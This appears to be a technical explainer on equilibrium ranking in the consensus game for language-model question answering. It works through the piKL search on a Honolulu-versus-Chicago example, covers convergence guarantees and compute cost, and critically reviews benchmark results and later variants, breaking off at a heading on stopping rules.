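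A larger penalty would remove the problem in this example. The Chicago equilibrium still exists at λ = 0.18 but is gone at λ = 0.19, leaving only the Honolulu equilibrium. However, a larger λ also leaves the players less committed to an answer and closer to their starting policies, and it can't help when those policies favour the wrong city.

The number of candidates also matters, because adding more spreads the generator's probability more thinly and gives the discriminator less incentive to change its policy on each one. For n candidates with neutral starting policies, the undecided equilibrium is unstable only when λ is below 1 / √(8n), which is 0.177 for four candidates and 0.079 for twenty. At λ = 0.1, a tiny preference can therefore grow to near-certainty with four candidates but tends to fade with twenty.

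### How close is close?

Jacob and colleagues call their second aim reasonableness, meaning that the final strategies should stay as near as possible to what the model originally said. They support it with a guarantee from piKL that each player's average strategy over the search ends up within a KL divergence of roughly 1/λ from its starting policy. (One sentence in their appendix calls this distance proportional to λ, but the formula beside it has 1/λ, which makes sense because a larger penalty should keep the players closer.)

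For λ = 0.1 the limit is 10, which is very loose. Putting all the probability on a candidate that started with probability q gives a divergence of log(1/q), which is only 1.39 for one of four equally likely options. A limit of 10 allows near-certainty in any candidate whose starting probability exceeds e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005.

The original theorem, from the 2021 paper by Jacob and colleagues, gives a somewhat tighter limit. It is the largest possible payoff divided by λ, plus a term that shrinks as the search continues. Because of the coin, each of the generator's two decisions can contribute at most ½ to the payoff, so the limit falls to 5. The generator can still become nearly certain of any candidate that starts with a probability above about 0.7%.

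The equilibrium conditions are stricter than either version of the guarantee. At λ = 0.1, the discriminator can multiply a candidate's odds by at most 148, even if it fully accepts that candidate and rejects all the others. A candidate that starts at 0.005% can reach only 0.7%, and one that starts at 1% can reach 60%. This limit protects against answers that the model considers absurd, such as Nairobi if its starting probability is tiny, but it gives almost no protection against a plausible mistake. A candidate that starts at 25% can reach 98%, and Chicago starts at 56%.

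## Running the search and reading off an answer

The search approaches an equilibrium by repeating the game many times. After each round, each player adjusts its strategy to how the other has played so far. Jacob and colleagues run 5,000 rounds for every question. The rounds require only arithmetic on the scores already collected, so the language model generates nothing further.

### Regret

Regret measures how much a player has lost by not using the best single strategy from the beginning. Suppose the generator earns an average of 0.60 over 100 iterations, and the best fixed strategy would have earned 0.65 against the same moves by the discriminator. Its regret is then 100 × 0.05 = 5. In symbols, after T iterations:

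Reg_G(T) = max_π Σ_t U_G(π, π_D⁽ᵗ⁾) − Σ_t U_G(π_G⁽ᵗ⁾, π_D⁽ᵗ⁾)

Here U_G is the generator's payoff minus the penalty for moving away from its starting policy, and both sums run over the T iterations. The comparison strategy π can be chosen in hindsight, but it must be the same in every iteration. The discriminator's regret has the same form.

With a no-regret algorithm, this total grows more slowly than the number of iterations, so the average regret per iteration falls towards zero. Low regret doesn't guarantee a good payoff. Ignoring penalties, if the discriminator always guesses "correct", the generator earns ½ whatever it sends, so its regret is zero.

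### One small problem for each decision

The generator's strategy consists of two lists of probabilities, one for the signal "correct" and one for "incorrect". Its payoff is the sum of two parts, each depending on only one list. The generator can therefore improve the lists separately, and its total regret is at most the sum of the regrets for the two lists. The discriminator's payoff splits in the same way into one part per candidate. A question with four options gives six small problems: two in which the generator spreads its probability over four answers, and four in which the discriminator divides its probability between two labels.

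*Online Convex Optimization for Sequential Decision Processes and Extensive-Form Games* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2018) proves a general version of this for games in which a player makes many decisions in sequence. The theorem bounds the total regret by a weighted sum of the regrets at the individual decisions, where each weight is the probability that the player's own earlier choices lead to that decision. It generalises counterfactual regret minimisation, the method behind several programs that beat professional poker players, and allows payoffs with a curved penalty such as the KL divergence. The consensus game needs little of this generality because each player decides only once per round. Every weight is therefore 1, and the split is already visible in the payoff formula.

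### The piKL updates

The players solve these small problems with piKL, the algorithm from the Diplomacy work. Each player keeps a running average of what every option would have earned:

Q_G⁽ᵗ⁾(y | x, v) = (1 / 2t) × Σ π_D⁽ᵗᵃᵘ⁾(v | x, y), with tau running from 1 to t

Q_D⁽ᵗ⁾(v | x, y) = (1 / 2t) × Σ π_G⁽ᵗᵃᵘ⁾(y | x, v), with tau running from 1 to t

The value of sending Honolulu for "correct" is thus half the average probability with which the discriminator has guessed "correct" on Honolulu. The half comes from the coin that sets the signal. Both players then update at the same time:

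π_G⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾(y | x, v) ∝ exp{ [Q_G⁽ᵗ⁾(y | x, v) + λ_G log π_G⁽¹⁾(y | x, v)] / [1/(η_G t) + λ_G] }

π_D⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾(v | x, y) ∝ exp{ [Q_D⁽ᵗ⁾(v | x, y) + λ_D log π_D⁽¹⁾(v | x, y)] / [1/(η_D t) + λ_D] }

The learning rates η_G and η_D control how quickly the players respond. Jacob and colleagues set both learning rates and both regularisation strengths to 0.1 in nearly all their experiments, and say that tuning them would improve the results.

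The first term in the numerator raises the probability of options that have done well against the other player. The second pulls the strategy towards the starting policy, and its influence does not fade with time. With λ set to zero, only the first term would remain, and the formula would become hedge, an older algorithm in which an option's probability grows exponentially with its past rewards. Jacob and colleagues built piKL by adding this pull to hedge.

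With η = λ = 0.1, the denominator is 10/t + 0.1. It equals 10.1 at the first update, 0.2 after 100 iterations and 0.102 after 5,000. The large denominator at the start brings all the exponents close to zero, so the players give every option almost the same probability at first and favor some options more strongly later. In the long run the denominator approaches λ. If both strategies have stopped changing by then, each average is half of the other player's current probability, and the updates become the equilibrium conditions from the previous section.

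A program can update the average strategy at each iteration without storing the whole history. In *Regularized Conventions*, Jacob and colleagues multiply the old average by t/(t + 1) and add the newest strategy divided by t + 1. The Diplomacy version of piKL draws a random move at each iteration, but here the players respond to each other's full probabilities, so the same scores always lead to the same answer.

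### From the starting policies to Honolulu

With the starting policies of the running example, the generator's first update for the signal "correct" goes as follows:

1. Halving the discriminator's probabilities of "correct", 0.683 and 0.350, gives Honolulu a value of 0.341 and Chicago 0.175.
2. The pull of the starting policy adds 0.1 × log 0.443 = −0.081 for Honolulu and 0.1 × log 0.557 = −0.059 for Chicago. The totals are 0.260 and 0.116.
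3. Dividing by 10.1 leaves 0.0257 and 0.0115.
4. Taking exponentials gives 1.026 and 1.012, which rescale to 0.504 and 0.496.

The discriminator's first update is even flatter, at 0.501 for Honolulu and 0.500 for Chicago. One update removes nearly all of both players' visible preferences, which return slowly over the following iterations.

| Iteration | Generator sends Honolulu for "correct" | Discriminator guesses "correct" on Honolulu | Discriminator guesses "correct" on Chicago |
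|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (starting policies) | 0.443 | 0.683 | 0.350 |
| 2 | 0.504 | 0.501 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| 300 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 5,000 | 0.986 | 0.994 | 0.007 |
| Equilibrium | 0.991 | 0.997 | 0.004 |

From about the 12th iteration to the 23rd, the generator gives Honolulu a slightly lower probability than Chicago, as low as 0.4995. This happens because the discriminator's first strategy, which clearly favoured Honolulu, has less and less weight in the average, while the generator's initial preference for Chicago still influences its strategy. The discriminator's preference for Honolulu then grows again and shifts the generator back towards Honolulu. Stopping at the 15th iteration and ranking by the generator would have returned the wrong city.

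Even after 5,000 iterations, the players have not fully reached equilibrium, because they respond to averages that still include the early, undecided rounds. The generator's average probability for Honolulu over the whole run is only about 0.94, which keeps the discriminator slightly short of equilibrium. The remaining gap doesn't affect the choice between the two cities, though slow convergence can matter in other cases.

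### Why the search ends at Honolulu

The example has another committed equilibrium, in which both players treat Chicago as correct. The search does not reach it because the discriminator's initial preference for Honolulu is stronger than the generator's preference for Chicago.

The ratio of the generator's two raw scores is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 for Honolulu and 0.70 / 0.60 = 1.17 for Chicago, so the generator favours Chicago by a factor of 1.56. The discriminator's odds of "correct" are 0.80 / 0.20 = 4 for Honolulu and 0.50 / 0.50 = 1 for Chicago, so it favours Honolulu by a factor of 4. (Both factors are the same before and after normalisation.)

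To see how these factors enter the search, define two gaps, both averaged over the iterations so far:

- Δ_G is the generator's probability of sending Honolulu for "correct" minus its probability of sending Honolulu for "incorrect".
- Δ_D is the discriminator's probability of guessing "correct" on Honolulu minus the same probability on Chicago.

While all the probabilities are close to ½, the updates are nearly linear. With s = 10t / (100 + t), they give:

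new generator gap ≈ (s/4) × [Δ_D + 0.1 × log(1/1.56)]

new discriminator gap ≈ (s/4) × [Δ_G + 0.1 × log 4]

Adding the two lines shows that the combined gap reinforces itself, with a constant term of 0.1 × log(4 / 1.56) = 0.094 in favour of Honolulu. Once the gap is positive, each player's preference strengthens the other's until both are nearly certain. The starting strategies also affect the gap through the averages, but they account for less than a tenth of it by iteration 100.

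The push of 0.094 also matches the difference between the two equilibria when each is scored by its payoff minus all penalties. In this case the search finds the better equilibrium.

Multiplying each candidate's generator ratio by its discriminator odds gives 0.75 × 4 = 3 for Honolulu and 1.17 × 1 = 1.17 for Chicago. With two candidates and equal settings for both players, the candidate with the larger product should win the search except in very close cases, so 5,000 iterations of play mostly reproduce this multiplication. If the discriminator had given Chicago 0.75 instead of 0.50, Chicago's product would have been 1.17 × 3 = 3.5 and the search would have picked it, even though the discriminator still rated Honolulu higher.

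The match is looser with more candidates. For n candidates, the same approximation gives the log of the generator's ratio a weight of √(2/n) relative to the log of the discriminator's odds. This weight is about 0.71 for four candidates, so the discriminator has somewhat more influence. The approximation also describes only the early stage, and several candidates may still be possible answers when it stops being accurate.

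The regularisation strengths also shift the balance, because each player's initial log-probabilities are multiplied by its own λ. On HHH, Jacob and colleagues also tried 0.01 for the generator and 1.0 for the discriminator, which gives the discriminator's log-probabilities 100 times the weight of the generator's. The answer then depends almost entirely on the discriminator.

### The same certainty about a false answer

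Suppose the question had been about Michelle Obama, who was born in Chicago, with the same two candidates and the same six scores from the model. The search would run identically. After 5,000 iterations, the generator would send Honolulu, the wrong answer, for "correct" with a probability of 0.986, and the discriminator would accept it with a probability of 0.994.

The search turns a mixed set of preferences into near-certainty about one answer, and it does this as readily for a false answer as for a true one. In the Michelle Obama version, the generator's starting policy favours the right city, but the search settles on a wrong answer.

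The final probabilities are also a poor measure of how strong the evidence was, because they mostly reflect λ. With neutral starting policies, the committed equilibria at λ = 0.1 put 0.993 on one city. The generator's probability in the running example is almost the same, 0.991, although the scores there favour Honolulu by a factor of 2.57. A much weaker preference would take longer to build up but would end at about the same probability. To judge how sure the model was, it helps to keep the starting policies, which at least show that the two players disagreed.

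### Ranking the candidates

The last step is to read an answer from the final strategies in one of two ways. ER-G ranks each candidate y by π_G(y | x, correct), the generator's final probability of sending it when the signal is "correct". ER-D ranks it by π_D(correct | x, y), the discriminator's final probability of guessing "correct" given that candidate. Both rank Honolulu first in the running example.

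The two rankings can differ when there are more candidates, because the generator's probabilities must add up to 1 while the discriminator can accept several answers at once. The signal is "correct" half the time, and the game allows more than one answer to stand for it. With four candidates, neutral starting policies and λ = 0.1, one stable equilibrium has two answers meaning "correct" and two meaning "incorrect". When the signal is "correct", the generator sends each of the first two with a probability of about 0.49, and the discriminator accepts each with a probability of about 0.92. The players agree on this code, but two answers tie for first place. With real scores, differences between the starting policies have to break the tie.

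### What the theorems guarantee

The strongest proven result concerns regret. Bakhtin and colleagues showed that a piKL player's regret grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the number of iterations, whatever the other player does. For each of the small problems, their bound is approximately

(W² / 4) × min{2 log T / λ, Tη} + (log n) / η

where W is the largest possible payoff and n the number of options. (A further constant is close to zero in this example.) With W = ½, two cities, and the usual settings, the bound after 5,000 iterations is about 10.6 + 6.9 = 17.6 for each signal. This is 0.0035 per iteration, and doubling the number of iterations would add less than 1 to the total.

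When the players have low regret, the distribution of strategy pairs they use across iterations approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of strategies from which no player would gain, on average, by committing in advance to one fixed strategy. The players' choices may be linked, and a Nash equilibrium is the special case in which they randomise independently.

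This is a weak guarantee for ranking answers. Suppose there are no penalties and both players see the same coin toss before each round. On heads they use the code in which Honolulu means "correct", and on tails the code in which Chicago does. They earn the maximum payoff every time, but if one player stuck to a single code while the other followed the coin, they would earn only ½ on average. This is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium. Yet each city means "correct" half the time, so the players' average strategies rank neither above the other.

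Equilibrium ranking needs a stronger result, called last-iterate convergence, because ER-G and ER-D use the players' final strategies, not their average strategies. Bakhtin and colleagues proved last-iterate convergence for piKL in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Neither that proof nor their uniqueness result covers games where the players share a payoff.

Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2022) prove a convergence theorem for potential games, a class that includes the consensus game, in *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games*. They study mirror descent, a family of algorithms in which each player takes a limited step from its latest strategy towards a better payoff. If the steps are small enough, each one either raises a single function that tracks every player's gains or leaves it unchanged. Because that function has a maximum, the steps must eventually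 shrink. With a suitable regulariser, within a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε², the players reach a pair of strategies where neither can gain more than ε by changing its own.

The regulariser has to be smooth, meaning that its slope can't change too abruptly. The KL divergence isn't smooth, because its slope grows without limit as a probability approaches zero. In the 2023 version of *The Consensus Game*, Jacob and colleagues argued that a small perturbation of the KL term would fix this, and that methods similar to piKL would then converge to a regularised Nash equilibrium, but they did not use the perturbation in their experiments. In the version published in 2024, they dropped this argument and stated that they provide no formal guarantee of convergence. They relied instead on the general behaviour of potential games and on having seen good convergence in practice.

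Anagnostides and colleagues point out that if all players use no-regret algorithms and their strategies converge, the limit must still be a Nash equilibrium. There is good reason to expect convergence, because piKL's later iterations closely resemble fictitious play, a classic procedure in which each player responds to the other's average past behaviour and which converges in potential games. The worked example is consistent with this. But even a full proof of convergence would not show which equilibrium the search reaches, and the answer depends on that equilibrium.

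### Computing cost

Each iteration takes a few operations per candidate, so the running time grows in proportion to the number of candidates. Jacob and colleagues measured about 40 microseconds per iteration with unoptimised code, in experiments where most questions had four candidates. At that speed, 5,000 iterations take 0.2 seconds, and with twenty candidates they would take up to a second.

The search takes about 0.2 seconds per question. The researchers call this negligible compared with running the language model, which is debatable for short questions. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion operations to process a token. Scoring four options takes twelve prompts, or about 34 trillion operations if each prompt is 200 tokens long. A chip that sustains 100 trillion operations per second finishes in about a third of a second, which is not much longer than the search.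 For 10,000 questions handled one after another, the search alone would take 33 minutes.

This is easy to reduce in practice because the questions are independent, so a program can update thousands of them at once. Changing how the players update may also help. Zhang and colleagues have each player in their rival game respond to the other's latest strategy instead of its average strategy, and they report reaching agreement 30 times faster.

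## Checking the accuracy gain against simpler rankings

The search takes so little compute that even a small gain in accuracy could justify it. Measuring what the search adds requires comparing it with rankings that use the same scores without searching. Jacob and colleagues made several such comparisons on LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B. Both models are now far behind the best of their size, so the results are useful mainly for what they show about the method.

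### The 2023 results

The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions each ranking got right. "Raw product" is the generator's probability multiplied by the discriminator's, before any normalisation. RACE-Middle and RACE-High come from English exams for middle-school and high-school students.

| Benchmark | Model | Generator | Raw product | Self-contrastive | Discriminator | ER-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
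| MMLU | 7B | 30.4 | 33.1 | 30.5 | 40.4 | 39.9 |
| MMLU | 13B | 41.7 | 41.8 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 45.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 7B | 68.2 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 52.5 | 71.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 13B | 71.2 | 71.5 | 73.0 | 65.0 | 76.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 7B | 47.3 | 47.4 | 56.5 | 42.7 | 58.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 13B | 51.9 | 52.1 | 59.3 | 48.5 | 61.4 |
| RACE-Middle | 7B | 57.7 | 57.7 | 60.4 | 51.5 | 63.5 |
| RACE-Middle | 13B | 60.1 | 60.2 | 64.8 | 58.3 | 68.6 |
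| RACE-High | 7B | 46.4 | 46.3 | 53.1 | 46.0 | 56.4 |
| RACE-High | 13B | 47.9 | 48.4 | 58.9 | 55.1 | 62.8 |
| HHH | 7B | 59.3 | 57.9 | 67.4 | 70.1 | 71.5 |
| HHH | 13B | 60.2 | 59.7 | 57.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |

ER-G stays within 0.7 points of ER-D in every row. Jacob and colleagues reported the same figures in their 2023 preprint and 2024 conference version.

ER-D beats the generator in all twelve rows, by about 8 points on average. It also beats the best of the four simpler rankings in ten rows, by 1.4 to 3.9 points. This comparison is demanding because a user wouldn't know in advance which of the four would do best. With the 7B model, the discriminator is by far the best of the four on MMLU and by far the worst on ARC-Easy, while ER-D does well on both.

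Some of the lead over the generator depends on how Jacob and colleagues implemented that baseline. In its LLaMA paper, Meta reported higher scores for the same kind of ranking on several benchmarks. On ARC-Easy, Meta's figure for the 7B model is 72.8, above ER-D's 71.5. On RACE-Middle it is 61.1, which cuts ER-D's lead from 5.8 points to 2.4. The two sets of baseline scores are much closer on ARC-Challenge and RACE-High, where the gains are largest.

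### How much of the gain comes before the search

Self-contrastive ranking uses the generator's starting policy, so it includes the normalisation but not the equilibrium search. On ARC-Challenge with the 7B model, it raises accuracy from 47.3 to 56.5, and ER-D raises it to 58.3. Normalisation therefore accounts for 9.2 of the 11.0 points ER-D gains. On RACE-High with the 13B model, it accounts for 11.0 of the 14.9 points.

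Across the eight ARC and RACE rows, the average gain is 8.5 points, and self-contrastive ranking accounts for 5.6 of them. The generator baseline on these benchmarks already corrects for how common each answer's text is, so the 5.6 points come from the contrast with the "Incorrect Answer:" prompt.

On MMLU, by contrast, self-contrastive ranking adds 0.1 points for the smaller model and nothing for the larger one. This is probably because the standard MMLU format has the model answer with a letter, so there are no differences in wording to correct. Any gain from ER-D on MMLU must come from the discriminator.

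The data support some of the remaining gains more firmly than others. RACE-High has about 3,500 test questions, so the 13B model's remaining gain of 3.9 points is about 136 questions, too many to attribute to chance. The 7B model's remaining gain of 1.8 points on ARC-Challenge is only 21 questions out of 1,172.

Even where the remaining gain is solid, it isn't all due to the game. ER-D differs from self-contrastive ranking in two ways. It adds the discriminator's scores, and it uses the search to combine them with the generator's. Separating their effects requires a ranking that uses both sets of normalised scores without the search.

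### The missing control

The only ranking in the table that combines the two players without a game is the raw product, and it is a weak opponent. In ten of the twelve rows it lands within 0.6 points of the generator, so the discriminator hardly influences it. An invented example shows how this can happen:

| Candidate | Generator, asked for a correct answer | Generator, asked for an incorrect answer | Discriminator's probability of "correct" |
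|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.70 |

The raw product is 0.0100 for A and 0.0014 for B. The generator gives A ten times the probability of B, perhaps only because A is a more common phrase, and no plausible discriminator score can offset that. After normalisation, the generator's scores are almost equal, at 0.513 for A and 0.487 for B, while the discriminator's are 0.400 for A and 0.609 for B. The product of the normalised scores is 0.205 for A and 0.297 for B, so B ranks first.

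Jacob and colleagues did not include the obvious control, which is to rank every candidate by this normalised product, π_G⁽¹⁾(y | x, correct) × π_D⁽¹⁾(correct | x, y). This ranking takes one multiplication per candidate.

There is a good theoretical reason to try a product. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, start from a generator's probability for a solution, P(y | x), and a verifier's estimate that the solution is correct, V(y | x). If the verifier is well calibrated, then

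P(y | x) × V(y | x) = Pr(the generator produces y and y is correct | x)

Rescaling these products to add up to 1 gives the probabilities that the generator's solutions would have if the wrong ones were removed. The starting policies in the consensus game are not calibrated in this sense, so the argument doesn't apply exactly, but it is still a reason to test the product.

There is also reason to expect the product to do well against ER-D in particular. With two candidates, the search mostly reproduces such a product, and with four it starts close to one that gives the generator somewhat less weight. A weighted product might therefore match most of ER-D's choices without any iterations.

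The best test would be MMLU with the 13B model, where all four simple rankings score between 41.7 and 41.9 and ER-D scores 45.1. The generator and discriminator are about equally accurate there but often disagree, which is when combining them should help most. If the normalised product also scored about 45, the search would have added nothing on this benchmark, whereas a score near 42 would mean that the search has a real advantage.

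### Where the game does not help

On MMLU with the 7B model, the discriminator alone scores 40.4 and ER-D scores 39.9. The generator scores 30.4, not far above the 25 expected from random guessing, so it can add little useful information.

The worst result is on HHH with the 13B model, where the discriminator scores 69.2 and ER-D scores 61.1. Equal regularisation strengths give the generator's starting policy substantial influence, although it scores only 57.9 on its own. Jacob and colleagues raised ER-D to 70.6 by setting λ_G to 0.01 and λ_D to 1.0, which nearly removes that influence. This puts ER-D 1.4 points ahead of the discriminator, or about three questions.

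Someone who already knows whether the generator or the discriminator is better can therefore skip the equilibrium search. Equal settings are reasonable when nobody knows, but the HHH result shows that they can reduce accuracy.

GSM8K, the set of maths problems, tests the rankings differently because several of the twenty solutions sampled for a problem may reach the same final answer. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, picks the answer that the most solutions reach. For the other rankings, Jacob and colleagues scored each solution, added up the scores for each final answer, and picked the answer with the highest total. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of accuracy over five runs. Greedy decoding produces only one solution.

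| Method | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 10.8 | 14.9 |
| Majority vote | 14.7 ± 0.2 | 22.5 ± 0.5 |
| Raw product | 14.6 ± 0.5 | 22.5 ± 0.8 |
| Self-contrastive | 13.4 ± 0.3 | 23.1 ± 0.5 |
| Discriminator | 15.0 ± 0.6 | 22.5 ± 0.6 |
| ER-G | 13.0 ± 0.5 | 22.5 ± 0.6 |
| ER-D | 15.1 ± 0.6 | 23.0 ± 0.5 |

Nearly all the improvement over greedy decoding comes from sampling twenty solutions and taking the most common answer. For the 13B model, this majority vote adds 7.6 points and ER-D adds another 0.5, which is no more than the standard deviation. Self-contrastive ranking, which doesn't use a game, does slightly better than ER-D.

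The number of candidates may explain why the game adds so little. With twenty candidates and λ = 0.1, small preferences tend to fade rather than grow, so the players should stay fairly close to their starting policies. ER-D would then behave like the discriminator, and ER-G like self-contrastive ranking. The scores are consistent with this, as each pair differs by at most 0.6 points for both models. A smaller λ might increase the game's effect, but it wouldn't necessarily improve accuracy.

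### Beating much larger models

The most widely repeated result is that equilibrium ranking lets a small model outperform a much larger one. MIT's *Using ideas from game theory to improve the reliability of language models* describes the algorithm as "outperforming larger models". The claim is based on comparisons with LLaMA-65B, which has nine times as many parameters as LLaMA-7B, and Google's PaLM-540B, which has 540 billion parameters.

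| Benchmark | LLaMA-7B, generator | LLaMA-7B, self-contrastive | LLaMA-7B, ER-D | LLaMA-65B | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 47.3 | 56.5 | 58.3 | 56.0 | 53.0 |
| RACE-High | 46.4 | 53.1 | 56.4 | 51.6 | 49.1 |

Jacob and colleagues took the figures for the larger models from those models' own papers, which did not use equilibrium ranking. The comparison therefore changes both the model and the scoring method. The self-contrastive column shows how much the scoring matters. LLaMA-7B loses to both larger models with ordinary generator scores, but with self-contrastive scores it beats them on both benchmarks before the equilibrium search begins.

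The larger models would probably improve with better scoring too. In results cited by Jacob and colleagues, contrastive decoding brings LLaMA-65B to 59.7 on ARC-Challenge, cutting the lead of LLaMA-13B with ER-D from 5.4 points to 1.7. On ARC-Easy, LLaMA-65B with contrastive decoding scores 76.9, slightly above the 76.4 of LLaMA-13B with ER-D.

Changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the ranking. LLaMA-13B scored 46.9 on MMLU with five worked examples in the prompt and no game, and 45.1 with ER-D and no examples. LLaMA-7B did better with ER-D, scoring 39.9 compared with 35.1 for the five examples. These results support using better scoring on a small model when a large one is too expensive, but they don't show that the small model knows more.

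### Re-runs on newer models

Few researchers have tested ER-D again on newer models. Zhang and colleagues (2024) copied the 2023 ER-D scores into their tables instead of rerunning the method, and compared their own game with those scores. Their game scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.8 points, and lower on RACE-High with the 13B model, at 60.3 against 62.8. In a later version, *From Self-Check to Consensus* (2025), Zhang, Zang and Kainz report that their game improved DeepSeek-7B's performance on MMLU by 12.4%, but that result does not show how ER-D would do on the same model.

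Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, ran ER-D again on three models with about 7 billion parameters each: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek's 7B chat model, and a 7B Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. For each ranking, they took a majority vote of the three models' answers. GPQA, the fourth benchmark, consists of graduate-level science questions.

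| Benchmark | Generator | Discriminator | Raw product | ER-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.19 | 84.18 | 88.61 | 88.57 |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.01 | 70.68 | 78.03 | 77.52 |
| MMLU | 59.98 | 50.75 | 59.85 | 59.66 |
| GPQA | 18.08 | 9.15 | 16.29 | 16.52 |

ER-D no longer shows the large gains of 2023. On ARC-Challenge, its lead over the generator has shrunk from about 10 points to half a point, or roughly six questions. It trails the generator on MMLU and GPQA, and even the raw product beats it on three of the four benchmarks. It still scores far higher than the discriminator, so the game still protects against relying on the weaker player.

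The GPQA figures are best ignored. Its questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, but every ranking scores well below that, probably because something went wrong in the scoring or voting.

The other three rows should also be read with caution. Chen and colleagues propose a rival method and had little reason to tune ER-D. They did not test self-contrastive ranking, so the gain can't be split as it can for the 2023 results. They also combined three models by vote, which doesn't show whether ER-D helped one model and hurt another, as it may have. Used alone as a discriminator, without the game, Qwen2.5-7B scored 82.91 on ARC-Challenge, more than five points above the three-model vote with ER-D. The two DeepSeek models scored 57.18 and 59.83 when used the same way. Qwen2.5-7B alone also beat the vote on ARC-Easy and MMLU.

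The closest test on more recent models used the rival game of Zhang and colleagues. Hagen, Müller and colleagues (2026) applied it to free-form questions about medical images in *Wasserstein Equilibrium Decoding for Reliable Medical Visual Question Answering*. They tested five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, including three sizes of Qwen3-VL, and used another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to judge whether each answer was right. The table shows the average accuracy of the five models with the game's original stopping rule.

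| Benchmark | Greedy decoding | Self-contrastive | Discriminator | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 40.9 | 39.5 | 42.4 | 42.9 |
| PathVQA (pathology) | 13.3 | 13.9 | 15.9 | 16.2 |

The game beats greedy decoding by 2.0 points on VQA-RAD and 2.9 on PathVQA, but the discriminator alone achieves most of this gain. The percentages are consistent with test sets of about 200 questions each, so the game's average lead over the discriminator would be about one question. Hagen and colleagues tested whether their gains over greedy decoding were statistically significant, but did not test the gains over the discriminator. On VQA-RAD, the game raised the scores of four of the five models but lowered the score of the largest, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 40.5 to 39.5.

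The setup may also have limited how much the game could improve accuracy. To score a candidate as the generator, Hagen and colleagues put the candidate in the prompt, asked whether it was correct, and measured the probability of the reply "correct" or "incorrect". This is close to what the discriminator does. Two players that both judge candidates are likely to make similar mistakes, so agreement between them would help less than agreement between a real generator and a discriminator.

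### What a fair test would include

A new test of equilibrium search should give every method the same model, prompts and candidates, and should include these comparisons:

- The generator, self-contrastive ranking and the discriminator, each used alone. A gain over the generator by itself could come entirely from normalisation, as much of it did in 2023, or from the discriminator, as in the medical tests.
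- The product of the two normalised scores, both with equal weights and with one adjustable weight. The researchers should tune that weight as carefully as the game's λ, on questions that they don't use for the final score.
- For sampled answers, a majority vote and a vote weighted by the discriminator's scores. Fadeeva and colleagues include both among their baselines and report how many tokens each method generates, which matters when methods use different numbers of samples.
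- The same rankings on a larger model, if the researchers want to claim that the game makes up for size.

A plain majority vote can be hard to beat. *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* (2026) tested a voting rule from game theory that rewards strategic human voters for honest reports. When four language models judged 871 code-review items, every version of the rule was about one point less accurate than the majority vote.

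Comparing the game with the normalised product would take especially little computation, because both start from the same scores and neither involves chance. Only the questions on which they pick different answers matter. Suppose that exactly one of them is right on 60 of ARC-Challenge's 1,172 questions. For the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level, ER-D would have to be right on at least 39 of those 60, a lead of 18 questions, or 1.5 points. ER-D's whole lead over self-contrastive ranking was 1.8 points for the 7B model and 2.1 for the 13B model, so a single run on this benchmark could detect the game's contribution only if it made up nearly all of that lead.

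## Stopping the search and handling free-form answers

The consensus game's search runs for 5,000 rounds on every question, even when the players agree much earlier. It also treats every candidate as a separate answer. This suits multiple-choice tests, but free-form candidates such as "liver" and "hepatic region" can mean the same thing. Later researchers changed the game to stop sooner and to handle free-form answers.

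### A payoff for matching orders

In the Bayesian Decoding Game, a rival version by Zhang and colleagues, both players rank all the candidates. The generator ranks them by its probability of sending each one for "correct", and the discriminator by its probability of guessing "correct" for each one. Both players score 1 if the two rankings match and 0 if they don't.

A set of n candidates has n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible orders. Every order that both players share is an equilibrium, because a player who changed its order alone would lose the payoff. Four candidates give 24 equilibria, and only six of them put the right answer first, so an equilibrium picked at random is right one time in four, the same as a random guess.

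To narrow the choice, Zhang and colleagues subtract a penalty equal to the largest difference, over all candidates, between the generator's probability and the discriminator's score, with the scores rescaled to add up to 1. Unlike the consensus game, this doesn't penalise distance from the starting policies, so two players who both put 0.9 on Chicago get the same maximum payoff as two who both put 0.9 on Honolulu. All 24 orders are still equilibria, so the starting point matters here too.

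### Responding to the last move

In the consensus game, each player responds to the other's average strategy so far. In the Bayesian Decoding Game, it responds only to the other's latest strategy:

new probability ∝ exp{ [½ × other player's latest probability + λ log(anchor)] / [1/(ηt) + λ] }

The paper gives two versions of the anchor. In the main text, it is the player's strategy from the previous round. In an appendix, it is the player's starting policy, as in piKL.

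The search between Honolulu and Chicago is much faster with the appendix's version and the usual settings of 0.1. By iteration 100, the generator picks Honolulu when given "correct" with a probability above 0.85, compared with 0.54 in the consensus game.

In the main text's version, the first update flattens both players' preferences, and nothing afterwards pulls them back towards the starting policies. The generator's preference for Honolulu shrinks to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ by iteration 41, then grows to near-certainty by about iteration 130. A program that stores probabilities as 32-bit numbers can't represent such a small difference, so rounding errors could decide the answer.

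Averaging also helps keep the generator and discriminator from swapping answers. Under the last-move rule, if the generator strongly favours Chicago and the discriminator strongly favours Honolulu, each may switch to the other's last position, leaving them still in disagreement. Averaging makes the early updates small, so the two usually settle on one answer before they can swap.

### When to stop

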